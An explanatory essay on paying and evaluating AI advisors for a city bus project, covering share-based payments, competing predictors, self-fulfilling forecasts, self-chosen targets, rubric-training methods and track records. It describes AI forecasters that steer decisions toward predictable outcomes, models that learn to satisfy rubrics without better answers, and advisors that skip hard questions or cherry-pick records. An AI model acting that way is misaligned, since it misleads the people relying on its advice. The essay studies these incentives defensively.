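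The payment must also increase linearly with the value the principal actually gets. Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret this as giving or selling the advisor shares in the principal's project, each of which pays, say, $1 per unit of value. If the price rises with each share, the advisor buys until the next one costs more than it expects a share to pay, so the number it buys shows how much value it expects.

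In the simplest price schedule, the price of a share equals the number already bought, counting fractions of a share, so m shares cost m²/2. An advisor that predicts a value of m buys m shares. If the actual value is y, it earns m·y − m²/2. For an action with an expected value of v, the advisor expects to earn

m·v − m²/2 = v²/2 − (m − v)²/2

The first term is larger for better actions, as long as v is positive. The second term penalizes misstating the value. The advisor therefore does best by recommending the action with the highest v and reporting m = v.

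Suppose the city has two signal plans and measures value in thousands of minutes that people save each day. The large plan is equally likely to save 12 or nothing, so it is worth 6 on average. The small plan is certain to save 4.

| Recommendation | Value the advisor claims | Expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large plan | 6 (honest) | 6 × 6 − 18 = 18 |
| Large plan | 8 | 8 × 6 − 32 = 16 |
| Small plan | 4 (honest) | 4 × 4 − 8 = 8 |
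| Small plan | 6 | 6 × 4 − 18 = 6 |

An accuracy score would favour the small plan because its result is certain. With shares, the advisor prefers the large plan, and exaggerating its value causes a loss of 2.

The formula fails if values can be negative. An advisor that recommended a plan worth −6 and said so would earn 18, because it would hold a negative number of shares and profit from the failure. The city can rule out claims below zero and give the advisor one free share at the start, so that recommending a harmful plan always costs it something. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the same restriction generally applies to a group of experts, so none of them may profit when the project goes badly. They also show that two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected value must earn the same expected payment, even if one overturns the city's plans and the other changes nothing.

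When the result is either success or failure, the expected value is the probability of success, so the city can elicit the whole forecast. The training reward that Damani and colleagues used has this form. The recommendation is the model's answer, and its value y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is a bonus of y minus a Brier score of (m − y)², which equals 2(m·y − m²/2).

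Boeken and colleagues found a way to elicit more information if the principal knows that the options differ clearly in value. Suppose the city knows that any two of its plans differ by more than 1 in expected value, but not which is better. It can give the advisor one share and add a proper forecast score between 0 and 1. An advisor that recommended a worse plan would lose more than 1 on the share and gain at most 1 on the forecast. If the plans might be almost equally good, the city can add almost nothing for the forecast.

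### Other ways to keep the advisor honest

**Random choice.** Othman and Sandholm proved that if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no score that treats all outcomes alike gives a single advisor the right incentives. Chen and colleagues show that a principal can get honest forecasts for every action, but only if it chooses at random and might take any of them. It then divides the score by the probability of the action it took. If the city re-times the signals with probability 95% and leaves them alone with probability 5%, it multiplies the score by about 1.05 in the first case and by 20 in the second. The probability and the multiplier cancel out, so the advisor gains nothing by making either action more likely. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same scaling to score learning agents.

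The drawback is that the city must sometimes do what it believes is worse. It can do so less often, but then the payments become more extreme. If an action has a 0.1% chance of being chosen, its payment must be multiplied by 1,000. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a very bad action at random and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

Forecasts about traffic signals are easier to score because a city has many junctions. If 60 junctions qualify, the city can re-time 40 chosen at random and compare them with the other 20 in the same June. If it commits to this trial before it reads the forecasts, they can't affect what it observes, and ordinary Brier scores work for forecasts about re-timing the signals and about leaving them alone. Queues that spill from one group of junctions to the other would make the comparison less reliable. This kind of trial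 isn't possible when there is only one case, such as a city deciding whether to demolish its only bridge.

**Payments that offset the advisor's own interest.** Sometimes the advisor has something to gain from the decision itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between a park and a private banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative. Suppose the mayor picks the hall if the chance of rain is above 50%, and that choice is worth 0.10 to the forecaster on the scale of the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% but reports just over 50% loses 0.04 on the score and gains 0.10 from the decision.

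Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule that makes the payment and the forecaster's own interest add up to a proper score. Here the mayor would deduct 0.10 from the payment whenever she chose the hall. She has to know how much the forecaster stands to gain. If the true figure is 0.14 rather than 0.10, the remaining 0.04 is enough to make a misstatement of almost 20 points worthwhile. The city could likewise deduct the fee that an advisor's developer earns from re-timing the signals. But Boutilier's model doesn't deal with an advisor that prefers predictable actions, because it assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, just as the mayor's choice of venue doesn't affect the rain.

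**Separate systems.** In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the principal always follows an expert's recommendation, and the expert earns an amount proportional to the value of the result. A second expert forecasts the result and is graded by Brier score. The second expert can't change the action, so it has no reason to lie. A city could pay one AI system in shares for its recommendation, commit to the plan, and then ask another system for the probability that delay will be 5.0 minutes or less.

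This forecast is made after the city has chosen a plan, so it can't inform the choice. If the city would cancel the plan because of a pessimistic forecast, the forecaster can again influence the decision. The two systems also need to be independent. A developer that supplied both might have the advisor recommend predictable plans to improve the forecaster's scores.

**Competing predictors.** Hudson proposes that two or more AI systems forecast the result of every action, and that each receive its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. For each action, the city believes the most optimistic forecast, and then takes the action that looks best. Steering the city toward an easily predicted result no longer improves a system's score. If both systems are honest about re-timing, which has an even chance of success, each has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, so the difference is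 zero. The difference is also zero if they steer the city to an option with a certain result, because both penalties are then zero.

If one system says 20% for re-timing and the other honestly says 50%, the city believes the 50% and re-times the signals. The lying system's expected penalty is then 0.34, while its rival's is 0.25. Hudson proves that when all the systems know the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts for it in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no system can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones like this can guarantee that result. The forecasts for rejected actions may still be inaccurate, although the systems have no incentive to lie about them.

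Hudson tested the idea with small models in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training took account of how forecasts changed the principal's choice. Models trained only for accuracy learned to steer that choice. They became more accurate about the actions the principal took but less accurate about all actions overall, and the principal's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, the principal's results kept improving. Competition also stopped the steering in models that had already learned it.

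The theorem does not cover systems with different information. With such systems, if the city believes the more optimistic forecast, it might choose whichever plan a system had overrated. The method still worked in the experiments when the competing forecasts differed, which is somewhat reassuring, but the experiments were very simple. The competitors also need separate owners, since a developer that collected both payments would get a total of zero whatever the systems forecast.

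### Forecasts that cause their own truth

A forecast can change the result even if it comes with no recommendation. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw theirs. If the newspaper prints a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

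p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is exactly right once readers have reacted to it. The table gives the expected Brier score (lower is better) for these three forecasts and two others.

| Forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
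| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

An AI that optimized only its Brier score would announce that a bank run was certain, and the announcement would very probably cause one. The honest forecast of 10% would leave the bank much safer but score worse.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never an honest one. For yes-or-no questions, a principal that knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a proper scoring rule that makes the error arbitrarily small. But the penalty for an error then varies enormously from one probability to another, so the forecaster would have little incentive to be accurate in some ranges. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper scores can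 reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

A developer can also train the forecaster without rewarding it for its influence. After each forecast, the developer treats the resulting probabilities as fixed, adjusts the forecaster towards them, and repeats the process. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions this leads to an honest forecast, but which one depends on where the forecaster starts. In the bank example, a forecaster that began at 30% would settle at 10%, and one that began at 70% would settle at 90%. Both forecasts would be honest, but the bank's customers would much prefer the 10% outcome.

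Some forecasts turn out wrong because people act on them. Boeken and colleagues describe a stylised epidemic in which a forecast of many cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, so cases rise. No unconditional forecast can be right in this example, but a conditional forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it can be right if the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision.

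The bus claims are already conditional on whether the city re-times the signals, but passengers may also react to the claims themselves. If the city announces that buses will probably be punctual, more people may ride them, and boarding will take longer. The city can avoid this by publishing only a cryptographic hash of the forecast in April and the forecast itself in July. It should also keep the forecast from the bus operator's staff, who might work harder to meet it or give up on it.

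### The city's own valuation as the measure

An advisor with shares wants whatever raises their value, so the measure has to be the city's own valuation of the result. A target works well in a forecast, but paying the advisor for reaching one is a poor substitute for that valuation. Suppose one plan has an 80% chance of bringing average delay to 5.0 minutes and a 20% chance of leaving it at 7.0, while another is certain to bring it to 5.1. If the city pays only for meeting a target of 5.0, the advisor will recommend the first plan, although its average is 5.4, because it would earn nothing for either 5.1 or 7.0.

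Leaving something out of the valuation is worse, because even an honest advisor will then recommend the wrong plan. The table compares two plans by the minutes they save or add each day for 30,000 bus passengers and 120,000 pedestrians.

| Plan | Passengers save | Pedestrians lose | Net saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long green lights for buses | 36,000 | 40,000 | −4,000 |
| Moderate changes | 18,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |

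If the city pays the advisor based only on bus delay, the advisor recommends the long green lights, correctly identifying the plan with the largest effect on buses.

The city can calculate the value of the June results from figures it already collects. Delay fell by 0.6 minutes more than at the comparison junctions, which saved passengers 18,000 minutes a day, while pedestrians lost 10,000 because they waited 5 seconds longer. The net saving, y, is therefore 8 in thousands of minutes. An advisor that had claimed only 6 would earn 6 × 8 − 18 = 30, apart from its free share. Subtracting the change at the comparison junctions doesn't distort the advisor's choice of plan, as long as the plan can't affect those junctions.

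Deciding what to count is harder for the city than doing the arithmetic. The formula treats a minute on a bus as equal to a minute waiting at the kerb, even in the rain. It leaves out crashes, noise and the harm to a passenger who loses a job because one bus was 40 minutes late. The city can give very long delays extra weight, because the payment has to be proportional to value, not to minutes. But officials may disagree about the weights, and any wrong weight will affect the recommendation.

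This is Hudson's main objection to paying for value. With competing predictors, the city doesn't have to write a formula for what it wants, because it can look at the forecasts and choose the plan it prefers. But it has to compare every plan's possible effects on buses, pedestrians and safety in advance. With shares, it has to value only the actual result. It could wait until July to do that, but the advisor would then have to guess what the city wanted, and officials could adjust the value to suit the verdict they preferred. The city should therefore write down the weights in April, before it asks for a recommendation.

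## Letting the advisor propose targets and criteria

The city can use the advisor's knowledge of achievable targets and good signal plans without trusting its motives. It can let the advisor pick its own target under a payment rule the city wrote. It can also consider criteria the advisor proposes and keep only those that predict results the advisor doesn't control.

### A target chosen under someone else's rule

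A manager who earns a bonus for beating a target has a reason to ask for a low one. Soviet planners had this problem with their factories, and in 1971 they introduced a bonus scheme that let each factory adjust its own target. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), worked out how a factory would respond to the scheme.

In the bus case, let y be the number of minutes by which average delay falls, and T the cut that the advisor promises. The city fixes three rates before the advisor chooses T. It pays b for each minute promised, adds a lower rate a for each minute of surplus, and deducts a higher rate c for each minute of shortfall:

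- If y is at least T, the payment is bT + a(y − T).
- If y is below T, the payment is bT − c(T − y).

Suppose the advisor considers raising its target by a tiny amount d. It gains bd for certain. If the result turns out above the target, the surplus is smaller by d, which costs ad. If the result falls short, the shortfall is larger by d, which costs cd. With F as the chance of falling short, the expected gain is

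d × [b − a(1 − F) − cF] = d × [(b − a) − (c − a)F]

This is positive while F is small and reaches zero at F = (b − a)/(c − a). The advisor therefore does best by raising its target until its chance of missing the target is (b − a)/(c − a).

With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, the chance is 1/2, so the advisor promises its median. If the city raises c to 5, the chance falls to 1/4, and the advisor promises its lower quartile. Suppose the advisor thinks all cuts between 0.8 and 1.8 minutes are equally likely, which fits its 80% forecast that delay will fall from 6.0 minutes to 5.0 or less.

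| Cut promised | Resulting delay | Chance of falling short | Expected payment if c = 3 | Expected payment if c = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 0% | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 1.05 | 4.95 | 25% | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| 1.3 | 4.7 | 50% | 2.35 | 2.10 |
| 1.55 | 4.45 | 75% | 2.29 | 1.73 |

The city only has to choose the rates, which it can do without knowing what the advisor believes. According to Weitzman, the rate b should reflect the value of a minute the city can count on, the rate a the value of an unexpected minute, and the rate c the harm from unexpectedly missing one. The bus operator can write a tighter timetable if it knows about a cut in advance. A surprise cut is worth less because the old timetable still applies, and a shortfall makes passengers miss their connections. The advisor shouldn't choose the rates itself, since a higher c would justify a lower target.

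The formula assumes that the advisor cares only about its average payment. A risk-averse advisor would promise less. Weitzman also considers a factory that can make up a shortfall through extra effort at a cost below c, and finds that such a factory promises more. For an advisor, the easiest way to make up a shortfall might be to persuade the operator to cancel late buses, so the scheme needs a measure that the advisor can't manipulate.

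The scheme is also a poor way to pay for recommendations. The payment equals b × y minus a penalty for error, which is 2y minus the absolute error when the rates are 1, 2 and 3. Suppose, as in the example about shares, that one plan is equally likely to save 12 or nothing and another is certain to save 4. The first earns the advisor 2 × 6 − 6 = 6 on average and the second earns 8, so the advisor would recommend the second plan even though it saves less on average. The city should therefore choose a plan before letting the advisor name a target.

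### When this year's result sets next year's rule

Low targets return if the city uses this year's performance to make next year's rule stricter. The Soviet bonus depended on how far the factory's chosen target exceeded a starting target, which planners tended to base on recent performance.

Suppose the city also pays only for promises above a starting target, and sets next year's starting target equal to this year's result. If the advisor promises and delivers an extra 0.3 minutes this year, it earns 0.6 more now and 0.6 less next year. The extra work therefore earns it nothing overall, and if the city never lowers a starting target, the advisor keeps losing 0.6 every year. If the city instead sets next year's starting target equal to this year's promise, the advisor can promise 0.3 minutes too little and still deliver the full cut, which costs it 0.3 now and earns it 0.6 next year.

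The Soviet plan was to fix the numbers for five years at a time. Weitzman thought that this reduced the problem but did not remove it, and he left the problem out of his model. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977), a comment on Weitzman's paper, began to analyse a two-period version. Weitzman also mentioned reports that some factories had trouble understanding the scheme, and he reserved judgement on whether it would work. Grigoriadis says in lecture slides for the Athens University of Economics and Business that the scheme did not work in practice.

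A city can fix the rates and starting targets for several years, as the planners intended. It can also base the starting target on similar junctions in other cities, where this advisor's results have no effect.

### Ofgem's menus

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, used a similar scheme for the companies that run gas and electricity networks. These companies are monopolies, so Ofgem sets each one a spending allowance, but the companies know more than Ofgem about their costs. Under a menu called the Information Quality Incentive, a company's spending forecast determined both an upfront payment or penalty and the share of any later saving it could keep.

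Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) sets out one of these menus. The figures below are percentages of Ofgem's own estimate of the company's costs.

| Actual spending | Reward if the forecast was 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| 110 | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 | −7.13 |
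| 130 | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | −11.38 |

In every row, the company did best if its forecast matched its spending, but the incentive to forecast accurately was very weak. A company that expected to spend 100 and forecast 110 lost only 0.12. It gained overall if the inflated forecast persuaded Ofgem to raise its own estimate by even a quarter of a percent. In Ofgem's example from a similar menu, a company forecast £105 million, spent £85 million and lost only £0.3 million of a £12.4 million reward because its forecast was inaccurate.

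More than halfway through most of these price controls, Ofgem found that companies' forecasts had systematically exceeded what they now expected to spend, in some groups by more than 20%. It acknowledged that some of the gap could be real efficiency. Real savings and inflated forecasts produce the same gap, so this evidence can't show how much the companies exaggerated.

The menu was also hard to follow. As Utility Week explained, Ofgem approved the best plans early and let those companies keep more of their savings. For the rest, it blended its own estimates with the companies' figures to set a benchmark, giving its own more weight. A higher forecast therefore raised a company's allowance, and the menu needed an extra adjustment to cancel that advantage. Ofgem showed that a simpler menu without the blended benchmark could give identical rewards.

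Ofgem considered a stronger version that would have raised the £0.3 million loss to £2 million, but decided to replace the menu instead. Under Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), a company's share of savings depends mainly on how well Ofgem can estimate the costs independently. The working rates were 50% for costs Ofgem could estimate with confidence and 15% for the rest, so a company with 60% of its costs in the first group would keep 36% of any saving.

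A separate Business Plan Incentive penalised incomplete plans and poorly justified costs, and rewarded forecasts below Ofgem's benchmark. Ofgem recognised that a company expecting lower costs might not say so until it had its allowance, then keep part of the saving. It therefore set the reward for a low forecast at the same rate the company would earn by keeping quiet. Weitzman's scheme pays more for a promised minute than for a surprise one for the same reason.

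Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Consultation* (2023) reports that outcomes ranged from a penalty of £64.1 million to a reward of £21.8 million. Ofgem judged that the incentive led to better and more ambitious plans, although companies and consumer groups found it subjective, complex and opaque. The incentive remains in the current round of price controls, according to Oxera (2025), an economics consultancy.

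The least successful part let companies propose extra benefits for customers and ask for a reward. Ofgem rewarded only 3% of these proposals in the first round and 13% in a later one, after changing the process. By 2023 it preferred to drop them, partly because they took so much work to write and assess. An AI advisor can write proposals with almost no work, so a city that invites them without a limit would have even more to assess.

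### Criteria that must predict correct answers

An advisor can also propose criteria for judging advice, though a model trained against a rubric can learn to satisfy it without giving better answers. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested RLCER, a training method in which a model writes criteria for its own reasoning, but a criterion counts only if it passes a test.

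1. The model makes several attempts at a maths problem, each with written reasoning and a final answer.
2. With a different prompt, the same model reads the problem and an attempt and writes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. It gives each criterion a number of points.
3. A separate verifier, which the researchers keep frozen during training, decides whether each attempt satisfies each criterion.
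4. A program compares these decisions with the list of attempts that reached the correct answer. A criterion counts only if satisfying it has a correlation above 0.2 with being correct, and if some attempts satisfy it and others don't.
5. As a problem solver, the model earns 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus up to 1 for satisfying the criteria that count. As a rubric writer, it earns the share of its criteria that count, plus 1 for correct formatting.

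Here is an invented case with ten attempts, five of them correct.

| Criterion | Correct attempts that satisfy it | Wrong attempts that satisfy it | Correlation | Does it count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks the answer by substituting it back | 4 | 2 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Avoids tangents | 3 | 2 | 0.20 | No, it must exceed 0.2 |
| States a final answer | 5 | 5 | None | No, every attempt satisfies it |

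The model can propose any target or criterion, but it controls neither the answer key nor the verifier. It gains nothing by proposing a criterion that every attempt satisfies.

Sheng and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 17,000 maths problems. Compared with training on correct answers alone, RLCER modestly raised the average score over seven tests, by 1.3 percentage points for the larger model and 0.9 for the smaller. The larger model's score rose from 34.8% to 37.5% on a 2024 maths contest but fell from 38.3% to 36.5% on medical questions.

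They also tried rewarding the solver only for satisfying its own criteria, with no direct reward for correct answers. Its accuracy still rose, whereas random rewards brought no improvement. Correct answers affected the reward indirectly, because they determined which criteria counted.

In another experiment with the larger model, the researchers rewarded its rubrics only for their format instead of training it to write better criteria. The average correlation between the criteria and correct answers stayed flat, whereas it rose under the full method. The criteria also became easier for the model to satisfy over time, while under the full method they became harder. The full method gradually achieved better maths results, but even the version without rubric training beat training on answers alone. So the filter was useful by itself, and rewarding the model for criteria that passed it kept the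 rubric from becoming too easy.

The advantage may depend on the setting. In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran RLCER with different training questions and a smaller judge, and the resulting model averaged 66.7% on 12 benchmarks. Rubrics from GPT-4.1 gave the same average, and rubrics from an untrained Qwen3 model gave 67.5%. They were comparing RLCER with their own method, which scored 69.3%.

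### What keeps a rubric writer honest

That method, EvoLM, is one of several from 2026 that train a rubric writer together with the model it judges. Two others are DynamicRubric (*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, 2026) and RACE (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, 2026). These methods all use a frozen model to apply the criteria, but they differ in how they determine which answers a good rubric should favour.

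| Method | Answers that a good rubric should favour | What anchors this outside the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLCER | Those that reach the correct result | An answer key |
| DynamicRubric | Those that rank higher in a set of examples | Rankings made before training |
| EvoLM | Mainly the model's later answers over its earlier ones | Only the frozen judge |
| RACE | Those that scored higher under the model's own earlier rubric | Only the frozen judge |

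The DynamicRubric paper explains why a rubric writer needs some evidence of which answers are better. Its method rewards criteria that separate a model's answers, because a rubric that gives every answer the same score is no help in training. If half the answers satisfy a criterion, the reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The opposite criterion, which favours the other half, earns the same reward. This reward alone doesn't show which half is better, so the researchers added the ranked examples.

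The examples made less difference than this argument suggests. Without them, average accuracy on six tests of preference judgements fell only from 58.1% to 56.9%. The model had probably learned roughly what good answers look like from its earlier training. Tencent has since put a model trained this way into WeChat's search service, where it increased searches, time spent and positive user behaviour. The paper gives no figures for these gains, and people may spend more time on a service without getting better answers.

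EvoLM assumes that training improves the model. If training instead begins to favour flattery, later answers will be more flattering, and the rubric writer will learn criteria that reward flattery. Some of EvoLM's rubrics also contain the expected answer. In one maths problem, the criterion with 80% of the weight required "the correct maximum area of 144". This helps a weak judge if 144 is right, but if it's wrong, the rubric will penalise every correct answer. The model has then written its own answer key, which Della Penna warned against.

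RACE has an even weaker anchor. It collects groups of answers that the old rubric failed to separate, then trains the rubric writer to separate the highest-scoring answer in each group from the lowest. If all the answers in a group tie, a fixed rule determines which one counts as better, so the writer may learn an arbitrary preference.

Even so, RACE averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM. Chen and colleagues also found that rubrics can become worse at separating answers as training continues. When they trained a model on EvoLM's fixed schedule, the share of questions on which every answer got the same score rose from 27% to 44% between steps 600 and 1,000. With RACE, which updates the rubric when scores stop separating answers, the share stayed at about 24% late in training.

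A weak anchor can therefore be enough to improve a model on these benchmarks, most of which have definite answers. Health advice is closer to what a city needs. Li and colleagues took pairs of answers to health questions and measured how often EvoLM's rubrics and expert-written rubrics scored the same answer higher. The two sets of rubrics agreed 58.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4.1's rubrics and 50% expected by chance. On research questions, EvoLM's rubrics agreed with the experts' 59.3% of the time. A city could use such a rubric writer for ideas, but not to replace experts.

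### When results are slow, few or disputed

A target menu carries over to city advice fairly well, because it needs only one measurable result for each promise, and the advisor can work out its best target before that result arrives. But RLCER's method for testing criteria needs several attempts at the same problem and immediate knowledge of which are correct. A city can't re-time the same signals in several ways in the same June. Sheng and colleagues also say they don't know whether their method works where no one can verify the answers.

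The city could instead test the advisor's criteria on old projects from other cities, where the results are known. But a criterion might pass this test because easy projects meet it more often. For example, reports that name a comparison group may come mostly from rich cities with good data, where most projects succeed anyway. To avoid this, the city should compare projects of similar difficulty.

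It also needs many projects. Suppose five out of ten projects succeeded, and six of the ten reports satisfy a criterion unrelated to success. By chance, the criterion's correlation with success will exceed 0.2, and so pass, 26% of the time. If the advisor proposes ten such criteria and they are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one will pass. With 100 projects in the same proportions, each unrelated criterion passes about 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten passes is still nearly 30%. If the city uses another 100 projects to retest the criteria that passed, the chance that any of the ten passes both tests falls to about 1%. RLCER can tolerate some criteria that pass by chance because it works through thousands of problems, but few cities have even 200 comparable projects.

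Disputed results cause a different problem. If officials decide which projects succeeded by how convincing the reports were, then "sounds confident" may predict success very well. The test would approve this criterion, and the city would start to reward confidence. Testing on more projects wouldn't help, because officials would make the same mistake with each one. The city needs results that don't depend on the reports, such as delays calculated from location records.

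A criterion that predicts success can also stop doing so once the city rewards it. For example, careful advisors may mention local roadworks because they have checked for them. If mentioning roadworks earns points, careless advisors will do it without checking. RLCER partly guards against this by continuing to reward correct answers and by retesting criteria throughout training.

### Conditions for accepting a proposal

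The city can accept a target from the advisor if the advisor had no say in the payment rates, the starting target, the measure or the choice of resolver. The advisor must also lose more by proposing an inaccurate target than it could gain by influencing anything else, such as next year's starting target. Ofgem's menu rewarded accuracy in every row, but the reward was too small to offset the gain from even a slight influence on Ofgem's own estimate.

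A proposed criterion has to meet stricter conditions. Someone other than the advisor should apply it, and it should separate good advice from bad on projects the advisor had not seen when it proposed the criterion. The city should limit the number of proposals and keep a record of those that fail. It should retest accepted criteria regularly and continue to score actual results alongside them.

Suppose the advisor makes five proposals for next year's bus project, and the city has records of 200 old projects to test them on.

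| The advisor's proposal | What the city finds | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A target of 4.7 minutes, under rates of 1, 2 and 3 | The city set the rates in advance and will keep them for five years | Accept |
| A rate of 5 for shortfalls | This would lower the advisor's best target to a cut of 1.05 minutes | Ask the bus operator what a shortfall costs |
| Give credit for naming comparison junctions | The correlation with success is 0.3 in both halves of the records, among projects of similar difficulty | Accept for one year, then retest |
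| Give credit for a clear explanation | Nearly every report satisfies it | Reject |
| Give credit for treating cyclists fairly | The old records contain nothing about cyclists | The council decides whether it matters and who will judge it |

The last proposal may still be good, because the test can only show whether a criterion predicts a result the city already measures. It can't show whether the city should care about cyclists.

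## Building and reading a track record

The advisor's forecast for June was wrong and its recommendation worked, but luck could explain either result. To judge the advisor, the city needs a track record, which is the full list of the advisor's past claims with their resolutions and scores. The list is informative only if the advisor can't choose what goes into it.

### Keeping the log

| Rule | What an advisor could do without it |
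| --- | --- |
| Log all advice automatically, including advice the city rejects | Point only to the projects that went well |
| Have the city choose the questions, or draw them at random | Fill the record with safe forecasts |
| Score refusals by a rule set in advance | Decline the hard questions |
| Give rival advisors the same questions, or adjust their scores for difficulty | Win by answering easier questions |
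| List the claims that are still open and those the city cancelled | Present early successes as the whole record |
| Record the model's version, settings and memory | Take credit for the record of a different system |

If the council turns down the new signal timings, the city can't score the 80% forecast, because it was about what would happen if engineers re-timed the signals. In July, the city can still score the 25% forecast for leaving them alone. If the city logged only the advice it followed, it would lose forecasts like the 25% one, and the record would partly measure how well the council picks among the advisor's ideas.

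The forecasting platform Metaculus has a fair way to choose questions. It runs tournaments between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026 it drew the professionals' questions at random from the ones it had set for the bots, and hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. A city could likewise list every transport decision due in the next quarter and draw 20 at random for the advisor to forecast.

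An advisor that can't choose its questions can still improve its score by refusing some. Say it is 95% sure of the answers to half of 100 questions and has no idea about the rest. If it answers only the easy half, its average Brier score is 0.0475 (lower is better). If it also answers the rest honestly, giving 50% for each, the average is 0.149. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, removes this advantage by treating a missing forecast as 50%, which brings the average back to 0.149. It also leaves out of its rankings any system that answers less than 95% of the questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). If the advisor declines to recommend a plan, the city can score it as if it had recommended changing nothing.

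Metaculus deals with refusals by ranking bots on their total score instead of their average. Each score measures how much better a bot did than the other participants, so a skipped question adds nothing. Metaculus reports that two bots in the spring tournament had averages good enough for the top five, but came 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions.

Comparing each forecast with others on the same question also adjusts for difficulty. A city with one advisor can instead subtract the score of its simple baseline forecast. It should keep a separate average for rare events, because they barely affect the overall Brier average. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Perfect foresight about the rare events lowers the overall average by only 0.024, while a moderate improvement on the even-odds questions,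 from 0.25 to 0.15, lowers it by 0.05.

Open claims matter because successes and failures can arrive at different times. The claim that bus trips will rise by 5% before 2031 could come true next year, but it can't fail until 2031. An early record of such claims contains only successes, so an advisor that gave every such claim a 95% chance would look excellent. Early rankings can also be luck. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the human experts on ForecastBench's preliminary table in March 2026, but only one still did by mid-April. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in this argument.

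The model's name alone doesn't identify the advisor. Metaculus ran two bots on GPT-5.1 that differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering. The one that reasoned more averaged 11.3 points and the other 4.6. In all eight such pairs, the bot that reasoned more did better. A developer could therefore build a record with a high reasoning setting and then sell the city a lower one that costs less to run.

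### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose two advisors answer the same questions and the city takes the difference between their Brier scores on each one. Say this difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the better advisor is ahead by 0.02 on average. An advisor loses that much by being 14 percentage points off on every question.

With n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√n, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. An average difference of 0.02 excludes zero if

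n > (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 384

But with 384 questions, the city would miss a real advantage of 0.02 about half the time, because the observed average will fall below 0.02 that often. To detect it 80% of the time, the city needs enough questions to make 0.02 equal to 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which takes (2.8 × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 784 questions.

| True difference in average score | Questions for an even chance of detecting it | Questions for an 80% chance |
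| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 384 | 784 |
| 0.05 | 61 | 125 |
| 0.10 | 15 | 31 |

A city that logs 50 claims a year would need almost 16 years to detect a difference of 0.02. In one year it can reliably detect only differences of about 0.08 or more. It would need even more claims if the advisors answered different questions, because differences in the questions' difficulty would no longer cancel out. If each advisor's own scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, each advisor would need about 1,200 questions instead of the 384 shared ones.

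Real data from the spring tournament show the same problem. Over 99 questions, the bot team scored 1.25 points below the Pros, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. If the true gap is 1.25, Metaculus would need about 830 questions like these for even a 50% chance of detecting it.

These figures assume independent questions. If questions come in groups of m and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r, n questions give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. Forty claims about the same month's traffic, with a correlation of 0.5, count as about two independent questions. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they count as about eight, and the city would need 96 months of such claims to match 784 independent questions. Metaculus gives lower weights to some questions that are likely to resolve together.

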